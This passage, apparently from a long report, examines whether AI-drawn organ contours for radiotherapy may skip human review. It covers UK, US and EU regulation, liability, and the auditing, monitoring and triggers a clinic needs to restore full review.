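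Rejecting a mask should also be easy. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check figures that they were told an AI had extracted from company reports. Those who had to correct every error they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag errors. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. The participants weren't clinicians, but reviewers who have to redraw every mask they reject have a similar reason to approve flawed ones. A clinic could let reviewers reject a mask with one click and have a colleague redraw it.

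A clinic that wants to compare full and selective review needs to know what share of bad masks its own reviewers catch. It can measure this by adding past masks that have known errors to a set of good ones and having reviewers check them in a training copy of the planning system, where no patient could be affected. The test needs a fair number of bad masks. If reviewers catch 28 of 40, the estimate is 70%, but the true rate could be between about 53% and 83%. In the example above, that whole range is below the 87.5% that selective review requires, so 40 bad masks would be enough to show that reviewers fall short.

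## Who may remove the review step, and who answers for errors

A clinic may not be free to adopt selective review, even if it finds that this would leave fewer bad masks than full review. The decision also depends on what use regulators have cleared the software for, what professional bodies require and, in the EU, a new AI law.

### The UK

NICE, which advises the NHS in England on treatments and technologies, has allowed temporary use of nine AI contouring products, but they "must be used with healthcare professional review of contours" (*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning*, 2023). The committee considered the risk low and had heard of no adverse events. But it was assessing AI contours that are reviewed and edited, so its conclusion doesn't cover unreviewed masks.

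One of NICE's experts estimated that 90% to 95% of AI contours in the head and neck would be accurate. NICE also heard that reviewers would nearly always edit something. Both can be true because each patient has many organs to contour. At those accuracy rates, if 17 organs are contoured and errors are independent, 58% to 83% of patients would have at least one inaccurate contour. A hospital that skips review for most masks could therefore still have to open most patients' scans.

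NICE gave the makers three years to collect evidence on editing, dose, staff time, errors and adverse events. The makers then submit their results under NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring*, and NICE decides whether the NHS can adopt the products routinely. The three years ended in September 2026, apparently without a published decision. In May 2026 NICE still listed the 2023 guidance, under the new number HTG695, and its *Prioritisation board decisions 2026* (2026), which run to April, do not cover contouring. The review condition therefore seems to stand. Even a favourable decision might not remove it, because NICE did not ask the makers how often masks fail when nobody checks them.

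NICE expects professionals to take its guidance fully into account, but the guidance is not a statute, and they remain responsible for making decisions that suit the individual patient. An oncologist can therefore depart from it for a particular patient, but that discretion is a poor basis for a standing policy of skipping human review.

Under Royal College of Radiologists guidance, the named person who approves an automatic contour is ultimately responsible for its clinical use. This is usually the clinical oncologist, but a hospital can delegate the task to a radiographer or dosimetrist through its local procedures under IR(ME)R, the UK regulations on medical radiation. Delegation doesn't allow the hospital to skip the check. The journal version, *Royal College of Radiologists Guidance Statements on the Use of Auto-contouring* (Mackay, Banfill and Bernstein, 2026), keeps this principle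 and describes these professionals as operators of a medical device.

The Royal College of Radiologists also holds that only a clinician's review can pick up one-off failures. This is too strong in general, because simple automatic tests would have flagged the fragmented kidneys and the broken spinal cord described earlier. But it is a fair warning about the tests that hospitals run before they start using a product. The College asks for at least 20 local cases per clinical protocol for these tests. If a mask of some organ fails in 1% of patients, a test on 20 patients has an 82% chance of including no failures.

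### The US

The FDA cleared Contour ProtégéAI, a contouring program from MIM Software, in November 2023. The clearance file, reproduced in Innolitics' *Contour ProtégéAI* (2023), includes human review in the indications for use, which set out what the product is for. Trained professionals use the program as an aid and must use suitable viewing software "to review and, if necessary, edit results". The FDA's clearance covers only those indications.

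MIM used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, here the previous version of the same program. The company tested its models on 754 images from 27 institutions. It measured how closely their contours agreed with reference contours on average, compared the result with that of an older MIM product, and had users rate the contours on a three-point scale. The file contains no data on patient outcomes. Average agreement can support using the program to draft contours, but not using those contours without review.

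To sell the program for use without review, MIM would have to apply to the FDA again with a new intended use. It probably could not use the 510(k) route, which requires equivalence to an existing product with the same intended use. It would then need either De Novo authorisation, which is for new types of device with low or moderate risk, or full premarket approval, which requires more evidence. A precedent from another field is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised through the De Novo route in 2018. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites.

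A comparable study of contouring would need to test the segmentation program, the predicted quality score and the cut-off as one system. It would need to include consecutive patients from several hospitals, count the failures among accepted masks of each structure, and estimate how those failures changed the radiation dose. To support a 2% limit, experts would have to check at least 149 accepted masks of each structure and find no failures. A product that outlines 60 structures would need about 8,900 reference masks, although one scan can supply many of them. A maker would do better to start with a few organs that the software draws well and keep the review requirement for the rest.

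### The EU

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Most contouring software should meet this definition, because European device law generally requires such an assessment from class IIa upwards. (The UK regulator told NICE that it expects most contouring products to be in class IIa or higher.)

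Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every contour. It requires separate verification of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Selective review could therefore comply if staff can open any accepted mask, see its score, replace it before treatment and switch the filter off. But the Act also requires hospitals to follow the maker's instructions for use. If those instructions call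 for review of every contour, a hospital can't use Article 14 to justify dropping it.

These duties don't yet apply to contouring software. They were due to take effect in August 2026 or 2027, depending on the type of system, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, so makers still have no finished European standard for human oversight.

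Some products may stay outside the high-risk rules for longer. Under the original Act, a high-risk system already on the market comes under those rules only once its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment clarifies the scope of this grace period.

Medical device law already applies, and device makers will eventually have to comply with the AI Act as well. Roussanov (2026), in *EU AI Act Omnibus*, points out that machinery was exempted from the AI Act's direct requirements but medical devices were not. The European Commission can limit particular AI Act duties for medical devices where device law protects people equally well. It is not yet clear whether it will do so for human oversight.

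A separate proposal, dated 16 December 2025 in the UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, could change the arrangement again. Roussanov explains that it would make device law the main regime for AI in medical devices. The oversight duty would probably move to device law rather than disappear. The European Union intends laws for products outside the AI Act's direct requirements to adopt rules that correspond to the Act's Articles 8 to 15, which include human oversight.

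The 2026 amendment also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude functions that solely assist users, automate work or add convenience. This does not affect a stand-alone contouring program, which is itself a medical device. A company that builds contouring into a larger planning system might argue that the contouring only automates work. That argument would be harder to make for a filter that decides which masks skip review, because the filter exists to keep dangerous masks away from patients.

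### When a hospital skips review on its own

A hospital that stops reviewing contours from a product cleared for use with review is using the product outside its intended purpose. US federal law generally lets doctors use a cleared device in ways its labelling doesn't cover, but the maker can't promote that use. Under European device law, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on a manufacturer's duties. Whether omitting the review step counts as such a change is untested. A filter the hospital writes itself may also count as a medical device, and the Royal College of Radiologists expects in-house contouring systems to comply with device regulations.

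Responsibility is harder to assign when masks skip review. If nobody opens the mask of a patient's parotid gland, nobody has approved it in the College's sense. If the oncologist who signs the treatment plan had to answer for the mask, they would be taking responsibility for something the hospital's own policy discouraged them from checking. Doctors rely on blood test results they haven't verified because a laboratory has tested the method and answers for its quality. A contouring service could work the same way if a named clinician and a named physicist approved the filter, the cut-off and the list of structures, and the hospital accepted responsibility for the result. The College's current rule doesn't provide for this, so either the rule would have to change or the hospital would be openly departing from it.

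Patients would also need different information. NICE asks hospitals to tell them that AI is in use and to explain what the professionals do. Its leaflet, NICE's *Information for the public*, promises: "A healthcare professional will always review the contours." Under selective review that would be false for many patients. An accurate version could read:

> A computer program outlines the healthy organs on your scan. A second program estimates how good each outline is. Staff check the outlines it marks as doubtful. They use the others to plan your treatment without checking each one.

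The hospital could let patients ask for a full check. In the earlier example, checking and adjusting took about nine minutes per head and neck patient, so the hospital could grant a fair number of requests before using up the time it had saved.

Records matter more once some masks skip review. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests using checklists to document that a person has reviewed the contours, and renaming the contours after review. Each mask should also be marked as either "reviewed" or "accepted without review". Otherwise staff may have to click "approve" to release the plan, and the record will show a review that never took place. The entry should include the software version, the predicted score and the cut-off in force that day.

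A clinic that treats 500 patients a year, outlines 17 organs in each and skips review for 60% of the masks will use 5,100 unreviewed masks a year. If someone discovers that one software version cut off the lower part of the parotid, the clinic must be able to find every affected patient. The AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but that minimum is too short because radiation injuries can appear years later. The clinic should keep the logs with the treatment record.

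### Liability

Courts in England, the EU and the US do not appear to have ruled on an injury caused by an AI contour that nobody reviewed. General legal rules give some idea of how such a case might go.

In England, a patient would normally claim against the NHS trust. The court would ask whether a responsible body of professionals would have accepted the practice, and whether that view stands up to logical scrutiny. Because NICE and the Royal College both require review, the trust would struggle on the first point unless practice had changed. The patient would also have to prove that a review would have prevented the injury. If physicians typically leave much of a large error in place, as they did in Essen, the trust could argue that review would have made little difference. No one knows how a court would respond to that argument from a hospital that had dropped the check.

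Doctors in England must also tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider significant. It is unclear whether a small chance of an undetected contouring error is such a risk. A patient might care more that nobody checked the contours than about how much this changed the chance of an error, particularly if a leaflet had said that someone would check them.

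EU countries have their own rules on negligent treatment, but they share rules on defective products. A 2024 directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A patient could then claim compensation from the maker of defective contouring software without proving negligence. The maker would reply that the hospital skipped a review that its instructions required. Anyone who substantially modifies a product can also be liable as its manufacturer under the directive, which might include a hospital that connects its own filter to a commercial program.

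In the US, malpractice and product liability are mainly matters of state law, so who is liable for an error could vary between states. Using a product outside its labelling isn't automatically negligent, but a patient's lawyer could present the labelling's instruction to review masks as evidence of what careful practice required. The maker could use the same instruction to shift blame to the hospital. If the FDA cleared a product for use without review, more of the dispute would probably be about whether the maker's tests and warnings were adequate.

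A hospital that wants to use AI-generated contours without human review should ask its insurer or indemnity scheme in writing whether its cover extends to this use. It should also check whether its contract with the manufacturer excludes it.

### Autonomous and staged use

Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, obtained European certification in 2022 for ChestLink, a program that reports some chest X-rays with no radiologist involved. It issues a report only when it finds no abnormality and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. This resembles the division between accepted and flagged masks. The certification shows that European device law can allow a medical AI product whose output nobody checks case by case.

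The comparison has limits. A normal X-ray report contains one claim, that nothing abnormal is visible, and a hospital can count how often that claim is wrong. A mask can be wrong at any point on its surface, and whether the error matters depends on where the tumour is. A contour, unlike an X-ray report, also feeds directly into a machine that delivers radiation. But contouring isn't always the more dangerous task, since a missed cancer on an X-ray can be far more serious than a slightly misplaced kidney outline.

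Review could also be removed in stages instead of all at once. In a hypothetical scheme for radiotherapy, oversight might loosen as the number of patients grows:

| Patients | What staff review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every mask, before planning |
| Up to the 500th | Flagged masks before planning, and accepted masks within a day or two of the first session |
| After the 500th | Flagged masks before planning, and a sample of the accepted ones |

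The middle stage can suit radiotherapy because many patients receive their dose over several weeks. If staff find an error after the second of 20 equal sessions, the patient has received a tenth of the planned dose and the team can correct the remaining sessions. This doesn't work for stereotactic treatment, which delivers high doses in very few sessions, so those patients' masks should stay under full review before treatment.

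The patient numbers here are illustrative, because the right ones depend on the failure limit. If staff check the same organ in 100 patients and find no failures, they can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without a failure, that bound falls to about 0.6%. A hospital should therefore move to the next stage when it has shown that the failure rate for a given structure is below its limit, rather than after a set number of patients. It should also write down in advance which result would send it back a stage.

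A staged plan would not determine who may authorize skipping human review. Oxipit needed a European certificate for ChestLink, so its case is not a precedent for a hospital removing review on its own authority.

### Delay, accountability and unequal errors

Staff shortages are the best reason to want less review. In a briefing that urged the government to fund contouring software, the Royal College of Radiologists (2025) reported a 15% shortfall of clinical oncologists in the UK. The national target is that 85% of people whose doctors urgently refer them with suspected cancer start treatment inside two months, but in 2024 only 38% of radiotherapy patients did. The College cites an audit in which AI contouring cut the time from scan to finished plan by up to nine days. Review that delays treatment can harm patients, and rules based only on the errors in unreviewed masks leave out that harm.

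But hospitals can get most of that benefit without skipping review. The College supports the software but asks staff to check every contour. The oncologist also has to outline the tumour and approve the plan, so skipping the check on the kidneys may not shorten a patient's wait. Skipping review would speed up treatment mainly where organ contours wait in a separate queue.

The financial gain is also modest. At the £65 an hour NICE used for a senior radiographer, saving at most 60 hours a year in the earlier head and neck example is worth up to £3,900, or more if consultants did the checking. The most expensive product costs £50 per plan and has to save about 47 minutes to pay for itself, but NICE's experts expected savings of 10 to 30 minutes. Dropping a nine-minute check would not make up the difference for most patients.

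The case for removing review may grow stronger as other steps become faster. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI Radiotherapy Planning* (2026) describes software that may produce a treatment plan in under a second. It could cut waits from weeks to days if health systems also deal with staff shortages, poor infrastructure and payment rules that cause delay. Once drawing and planning take seconds, human checks will account for most of the remaining time. In a country with very few oncologists, patients may wait months for treatment if every contour must be checked. UK policy hasn't moved toward removing review. A minister's written answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Radiotherapy* (2026), says the aim is for oncologists to use AI "to assist" with treatment. A national study of radiotherapy productivity was due later in 2026.

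The case against skipping review is strongest for patients on whom the software works poorly. NICE warns that training data may contain too few children, female pelvises, men with breast cancer and people with unusual anatomy or positioning. According to Innolitics' copy of the FDA file, MIM trained its models on 550 CT images, of which 56.4% came from men and 25.8% from women, with no sex recorded for the rest. Only about one image (0.2%) was labelled as coming from a patient aged 20 or under, although 64.9% had no age recorded.

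NICE expected that, under full review, weaker performance in these groups would mean more editing time for staff but would not affect care. That was optimistic, because reviewers can leave much of an error uncorrected, but they at least have the chance to fix the mask. Without review, errors can go straight into the treatment plan. The patients most likely to be harmed are then those already poorly represented in the data, even though everyone benefits from the time saved.

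A hospital may see too few patients in some groups to test the filter on them. Suppose that 10 of its 500 patients a year are children and the filter accepts 60% of their masks. The hospital would collect six accepted masks of a given organ from children each year, so it would take about 25 years to reach the 149 that a 2% limit requires. Hospitals could pool their cases, but until they do, groups this small should stay under full review. Makers could help by publishing results for each group, and NICE already asks them to disclose the make-up of their training data.

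Even with full review, people who only correct AI drafts may lose the skill to draw contours themselves. Selective review could speed up that loss by removing routine practice, or it could free time for training. NICE's committee wanted staff to maintain their contouring skills so that they could judge the AI's work. If a hospital lets those skills decline, it will struggle to reverse its decision to skip review when the software fails or a regulator withdraws permission. Staff should therefore spend some of the hours saved drawing organs by hand.

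## Checking accepted masks after review has been reduced

While staff review every mask, their corrections show the clinic when the software goes wrong. Mason, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation*, compared AI outlines with the final approved ones for 1,255 patients at a London hospital trust. In one two-month period, the software outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus in 5 of 11 patients. The reviewers' corrections revealed the fault, and the hospital reported it to the manufacturer. If those masks had skipped review, the shortened outlines could have gone into treatment plans unnoticed. The comparison would also have missed them, because a mask that nobody edits is identical to its final version.

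A clinic that stops reviewing some masks therefore has to replace this signal with a random audit, in which a specialist checks a sample of the accepted masks. Edit tracking still works for all masks while staff review everything, and afterwards for the flagged masks only. But flagged masks are the difficult ones and need more editing, so the clinic needs a new baseline for them. Otherwise the increase in editing will look like a decline in the software's performance.

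### Tracking reviewers' edits

At a Dutch hospital, van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, built a program that saves every set of contours twice, once as the AI drew them and once after the oncologist has approved the plan. It calculates four measures of the difference and plots them on control charts, which show successive values against limits based on past ones. The limits enclose about the middle 95% of past values. The program raises an alarm in three situations:

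- At least three of the four measures for one contour fall outside the limits.
- Nine successive values of a measure fall on the same side of its usual level.
- Six successive values rise, or six fall.

In six months the program compared 3,093 contours and raised 93 alarms about single contours, 12 of which the researchers traced to human error. It also reported 16 lasting or temporary shifts. Four concerned the humerus, the upper arm bone, and all four came after the hospital upgraded its planning software. Staff had noticed the same decline in their daily work. The other 12 shifts were temporary. Unusual heart contours became rarer after the same upgrade, so an update can help one organ and harm another. (RaySearch, which makes the planning software, gave one of the researchers a grant.)

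### Whether less editing means automation bias

In *Detecting automation bias in AI autocontouring*, Doolan, Karousiou and colleagues used edit tracking to study the reviewers. Four radiographers at a cancer centre in Cyprus edited AI outlines of organs at risk in more than 400 patients in 2023 and 2024. They edited 13 of 14 structures less than staff had during commissioning, the local tests before clinical use. In July 2024 the researchers showed the radiographers interim results. Over the next ten days, one radiographer edited far more, and the average surface Dice between the AI's outlines and that radiographer's edited ones fell from 0.95 to 0.66.

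The researchers read the fall as a sign of reduced automation bias. The fall suggests that feedback can change a reviewer's behaviour quickly, but it isn't evidence that the outlines improved, because the pilot had no independent reference masks. A score of 0.66 means about a third of the surface had moved by more than the tolerance. If the AI's outlines were good, the radiographer may have started making unnecessary changes. The ten days also covered few patients, whose cases may have been unusually difficult.

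Two of the authors work for Inpictura, which makes AIQUALIS, the tracking software used in the pilot. PTW, whose website hosts the poster, advertises detecting automation bias as a feature of its *AIQUALIS Software*. Both companies benefit if clinics see reduced editing as a problem that needs monitoring, though that doesn't make the measurements wrong.

The amount of editing during commissioning is a doubtful baseline for routine work. Van Acht and colleagues also found less editing in routine use than during commissioning for most structures, although the differences were not statistically significant. They think the difference in task is a likelier explanation than automation bias. During commissioning, staff had to correct each outline to what they saw as the truth. In routine work, the hospital told them not to spend long on edits that wouldn't affect treatment. Automation bias should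 also develop gradually, as people come to rely on the software.

In the London audit, the average surface Dice between the AI's outlines and the final ones rose from 0.87 to 0.97 over 18 months, and the share of outlines that nobody edited rose from 21.5% to 40%. Some of this was unrelated to the reviewers' vigilance. The hospital had changed its definition of the femoral head to match the software's and set the software to enlarge the spinal cord by 1 mm, and the manufacturer had improved its heart model. When those three structures were excluded, the average surface Dice hardly changed, but the unedited share still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%. Staff seem mainly to have stopped making small edits. They said they no longer corrected areas that didn't affect the plan. Mason and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was a deliberate choice or automation bias, and suspect both.

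The amount of editing is also a poor measure of a reviewer's quality. *Individual editing patterns of auto-segmentation in clinical use* (Simões, van der Velden and colleagues, 2026) compared five radiographers who had edited outlines for head and neck patients. The radiographers then judged a selection of these outlines without knowing who had edited them. The one who edited the left parotid least produced the least acceptable parotid outlines, but the one who edited the mouth cavity most also scored poorly for that organ. With only three outlines per person and organ, this is weak evidence about individuals. Still, a clinic that rewarded more editing could make its outlines worse. Two of the paper's authors also work for Inpictura.

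The European guide by Chupetlovska and colleagues suggests a more specific warning sign: the Dice score between the same AI model's masks and the edited ones rises while adjustment time falls. Measuring time as well helps because a reviewer who checks carefully and finds nothing to change still needs time to look. But a reviewer who has learned which edits don't matter will also get faster, so the sign is a reason to investigate, not proof of bias.

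Adjustment time is hard to measure as well. For *Evaluating AI-Assisted Contouring in NHS Radiotherapy*, Dobson, Thomas and Guerro Urbano (2026) took contouring times from a London hospital's workflow records and discarded entries of 0 minutes and of more than 300 minutes as implausible. That made sense for a study of efficiency, but a clinic looking for automation bias should investigate the 0-minute entries, because they could come from clinicians approving outlines without opening them.

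When reviewers start editing less, a specialist can check whether this reflects good judgement or automation bias by independently outlining a random sample of the reviewed organs. If the final masks are as close to the independent outlines as they were before editing fell, the missing edits were probably unnecessary. If the errors have grown, reviewers are overlooking them.

### Auditing a random sample

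The same method works for accepted masks. Each week, a program picks some at random, and a specialist outlines the organ before seeing the AI's mask, so that it doesn't influence the outline. The clinic then applies its quality standard to the AI's mask. An audit within the first few treatment sessions can still help a patient whose mask was wrong.

If 1% of accepted masks fail, an audit of 100 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one failure. The table also gives the chances of finding several failures.

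| True failure rate | At least 1 failure in 100 | At least 3 | At least 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 8% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 87% | 32% | 5% |
| 3% | 95% | 58% | 18% |
| 5% | 99% | 88% | 56% |

A clinic with a 2% limit could investigate every failure, enlarge the audit after three and restore full review after five. Restoring full review after a single failure would be too strict, because a filter with a true failure rate of 1% would then fail most audits. That filter would almost never reach five failures, but one with a true rate of 5% would stay below five 44% of the time, so the clinic needs the intermediate step. The clinic should also judge each failure by its consequences, and a single failure that seriously changed the dose is reason enough to restore review of that organ.

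At four masks a week, auditing 100 masks takes 25 weeks. The clinic in the earlier example uses 5,100 unreviewed masks a year, or about 98 a week. It would use about 2,450 during those 25 weeks, and at a failure rate of 3%, about 74 of them would be failures.

The audit would usually find its first failure sooner, after an average of 1/p audited masks if a share p of accepted masks fail. The clinic accepts about 25 masks for each one it audits, so by then it has used about 25/p masks, including about 25 failures. This number is the same whatever the failure rate, but the failures accumulate faster when the rate is higher. To reduce the number, the clinic has to audit a larger share. If it audits 20 masks a week, the number of failures falls to about 5, and auditing 100 masks takes five weeks.

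The larger audit uses up much of the time that skipping review saves. Drawing by hand took about two minutes per organ in the earlier head and neck comparison, so 20 masks a week would take about 37 hours a year, while skipping review saves at most 60. A clinic could start with 20 masks a week and reduce the number after several good audits.

A mixed sample can also hide a fault in one organ's masks. Suppose an update ruins half the masks for one of 17 organs, and the clinic accepts equal numbers of masks for each organ. The overall failure rate rises by 0.5/17, or about 3 percentage points, so the clinic might need most of the 25 weeks to notice a fault that affects every second patient. After an update, the clinic should audit each organ separately.

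Automatic checks can find such a fault faster. *Know your model* (Nicholson, Rangaswamy and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Dublin hospital audited 4,291 contours three years after introducing AI, and compared average organ volumes from before and after the change to detect systematic differences. A clinic can chart the average volume of its accepted masks without drawing any reference masks. If half the masks of an organ shrank by 30%, the average volume would fall by 15%. If volumes typically vary by 25% between patients, the average of 50 masks varies by only about 3.5%, so the fall would stand out within about two months. A gross error in one patient in a hundred would hardly move the average, so only the audit could find it.

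### Random and weighted samples

A clinic can find more failures by concentrating its checks on the masks most likely to be wrong, such as those with scores just above the cut-off and those of patients with rare anatomy that the exclusion rules didn't cover. In this invented example, 15 of 1,000 accepted masks are failures.

| Type of accepted mask | Masks | Failures | Random sample | Weighted sample |
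|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score well above the cut-off | 800 | 4 | 80 | 40 |
| Score just above the cut-off | 150 | 6 | 15 | 35 |
| Rare anatomy | 50 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| **Failures found on average** | | | **1.5** | **4.1** |

The weighted sample finds nearly three times as many failures for the same work. Its raw failure rate of 4.1% is much too high as an estimate for all accepted masks, so the clinic has to multiply the failure rate of each group by that group's share of accepted masks and add the results:

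0.80 × 0.5% + 0.15 × 4% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.5%

The weakness of the weighted sample is that it relies on the predicted score, which the audit is meant to test. If a fault raised the failure rate among high-scoring masks from 0.5% to 3%, the weighted sample would have a 30% chance of including none of those failures, compared with 9% for the random sample. High-scoring failures are a real danger. In the breast MRI study described earlier, the two versions of the network agreed on most of the bad masks that the filter accepted.

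The clinic should therefore randomly choose most of the masks it audits and estimate the failure rate from those masks alone. It can add a smaller number of masks near the cut-off or with rare anatomy, to learn sooner what kinds of failure get through.

### Introducing the filter in stages

Before any mask skips review, the clinic can run the filter silently. The program scores every mask and records which ones it would have accepted, while staff review them all without seeing the scores. This provides a baseline for the control charts and shows how often the filter flags masks in routine use, which can differ greatly from the rate in the calibration set. Van Acht and colleagues based their control limits on routine data because the commissioning data didn't represent routine use.

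Reviewers' edits during silent running aren't enough to show that the filter is safe. The physicians in Essen left most of a large error in place, so an unedited mask may still be a failure. To complete the test on fresh patients described earlier, specialists need to independently outline enough of the images whose masks the filter would have accepted.

| Stage | What staff review | When it starts | When it ends |
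|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Every mask | The standard, exclusion rules and cut-off are fixed | A structure passes its test, the flagged share is manageable and the hospital has permission to skip review |
| First structures | Everything except accepted masks of a few low-risk structures | Audits, records and staff for a return to full review are in place | Each structure has had 100 audited masks with fewer than three failures, none of which seriously changed the dose |
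| Wider use | Flagged masks, the audit sample and all excluded patients and structures | Each added structure has completed its own silent running | A trigger for full review occurs |

The first stage of live use may last a long time. If staff audit six masks a week, two for each of three organs, reaching 100 per organ takes 50 weeks. Having fewer than three failures in 100 is only a condition for continuing, and doesn't replace the stricter test that each structure passed before its masks began to skip review.

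Past edits can help to choose the first structures. These are some of the results from the London audit:

| Structure | Outlines nobody edited | Average surface Dice | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal canal | 83% | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Lung | 62% | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Oesophagus | 39% | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| Small bowel | 38% | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Rectum | 10% | 0.96 | 0.08 |

The spinal canal and lungs are natural candidates because staff seldom changed their outlines and rarely changed them much. The oesophagus is a worse choice than its 39% suggests, because its large standard deviation reflects occasional outlines that were badly wrong, and those are the errors a clinic has to worry about when nobody checks. Staff nearly always edited the rectum, but usually only a little.

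Frequent edits may also have little effect on treatment. ESTRO's *Abstract Book PART II* (2026) describes 33 months of monitoring in which fewer than 2% of the AI's outlines were outliers for most structures. The figure was about 20% for the pharyngeal constrictors, thin muscles used in swallowing, but the effect on dose was minimal even for these. Both datasets compare the AI's outlines with versions that clinicians had edited from them, so they leave out any errors the clinicians missed. Whether an organ counts as low-risk also depends on how close it is to the patient's tumour.

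### When to restore full review

The clinic should write down its triggers before the first mask skips review and name someone who can switch the filter off the same day.

| Trigger | What returns to full review | When the filter can resume |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the segmentation, scoring or planning software | Every structure it could affect | The new version passes the test library and a new test on local patients |
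| New scanner, scan protocol or image reconstruction | Patients scanned in the new way | The filter passes calibration and testing on the new scans |
| New contouring guideline | The structures it redefines | The clinic has a new standard and has repeated the calibration and test |
| Five failures in 100 audited masks | The structures that failed, or all of them if the cause is unclear | The clinic has fixed the cause and repeated the test |
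| An incident in which an accepted mask seriously changed the dose | That structure, at once | An investigation has found the cause and the filter has passed a new test |
| An unexplained change in average volume or the share of masks flagged | That structure | The clinic has explained the change and ruled out a fault |
| No completed audit for four weeks | All structures | Staff have caught up on the missed audits |

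Some of these changes are easy to miss. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that a software upgrade to a CT scanner can change how the scanner reconstructs images without anyone considering the effect on contouring. A contouring model can also produce different results after a change in hardware, available memory or a software library, even though its version number stays the same. The radiotherapy department therefore needs to hear about changes that its IT staff or the scanner's manufacturer might consider routine.

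The College recommends rerunning the software on a library of local test scans at least once a year and after any change in imaging, and adding cases to the library over time. For a software update, the clinic can first compare the new version's masks with the old version's on the same scans, so staff need to inspect only those that differ. But a library of 50 scans has a 36% chance of containing no example of a fault that affects 2% of patients, so a clean result should lead to another period of silent running before the clinic accepts masks without review again.

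When a clinic restores review because of a failure, it also has to recheck masks it accepted earlier. It should start with patients still in treatment whose masks came from the same software version. The restored reviews will need about an hour and a half of staff time each week, assuming about nine minutes per patient and ten patients a week. The College also wants clinics to keep a fully manual pathway available in case the software fails.

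### What each record must contain

Besides the software version, score, cut-off and review status, each record needs:

- the scanner, scan protocol and reconstruction settings;
- the version of the scoring program and the result of each exclusion rule;
- the AI's original mask and the one used in the treatment plan;
- for an audited mask, the independent outline, the specialist's name, the date, the result and any action taken;
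- for a mask involved in a trigger, the time when full review resumed and the patients included in the look-back.

The original mask is the easiest of these to lose. Contour files usually record the software and version that produced them, but the College warns that another radiotherapy system may drop this information when it rewrites the file. It advises archiving the original file after treatment. Van Acht and colleagues saved two contour files per patient, which together took up about 3 megabytes because the scan didn't need to be copied again. For 500 patients a year, that is about 1.5 gigabytes.
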